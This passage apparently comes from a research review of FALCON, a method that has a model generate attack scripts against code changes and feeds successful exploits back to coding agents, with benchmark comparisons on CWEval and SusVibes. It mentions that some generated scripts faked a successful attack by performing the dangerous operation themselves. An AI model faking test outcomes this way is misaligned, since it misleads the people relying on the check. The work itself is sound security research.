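In FALCON, one model writes scripts that attack the changed code. The scripts don't include an expected output, so the model doesn't have to predict one. FALCON runs them and records what the program does, such as which commands it executes. It discards scripts that faked the result, for example by performing the dangerous operation themselves. It then checks the remaining records for crashes, applies 21 fixed detectors for signs of a successful attack, and asks a language model about any record that is still unclear. The coding agent receives each successful attack as a concrete example of what to fix, for up to five rounds.

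Le and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of feedback for GPT-5.4-mini on CWEval. The table shows the apparent security gain, as measured by the feedback itself, and the gain in the functional-and-secure rate on hidden tests.

| Feedback | Apparent gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL's warnings | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model's judgement of the source code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
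| Generated security tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The last row is a reason for caution about SecGent, which also relies on a model to predict correct results. However, SecGent's repairs helped slightly, perhaps because its tests also check functionality and it discards repairs that don't raise the score.

The team then added FALCON to SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code on the 186 SusVibes tasks. The rates are averages over the three harnesses, in percent:

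| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Change in functional and secure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1 to 46.6 | 12.4 to 17.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8 to 71.0 | 20.3 to 25.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5 to 63.6 | 19.0 to 22.2 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 to 82.6 | 20.8 to 24.9 | +4.1 |

All four models improved without losing functionality. But GPT-5.4-mini gained only about a fifth as much as it did on single functions, and even the best model in the table produced working, secure code for only about a quarter of the tasks.

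One likely reason is that FALCON must recognise harm in what it records. A leaked password file is obviously harmful. But when a record shows a logged-in user changing a patient's details, as in the OpenEMR case, recognising the violation requires knowing that the user lacks permission. Many weaknesses in SusVibes depend on such permission rules. The attacker and the judge also used the same model as the coding agent, so they may have overlooked the same dangers it did.

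Agents' records on SusVibes also suggest that identifying the right danger matters. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RealSec-bench's, examined working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. The secure ones more often included planning, code and tests aimed at the actual weakness. The correlation with security was 0.47 for writing a relevant defence, 0.29 for planning one and 0.20 for testing it. These correlations don't show that testing is less useful, since an agent can test for the right danger and still fail to fix it.

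The same team trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to plan for security and write security tests as well as code. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving weakness types absent from the training data, the best version raised the share of tasks with working and secure solutions from 7.7% to 19.2%. The share with working solutions, secure or not, also rose from 20.5% to 38.5%, so part of the gain came from better general programming. Among working solutions, the secure share rose from about 38% to 50%.
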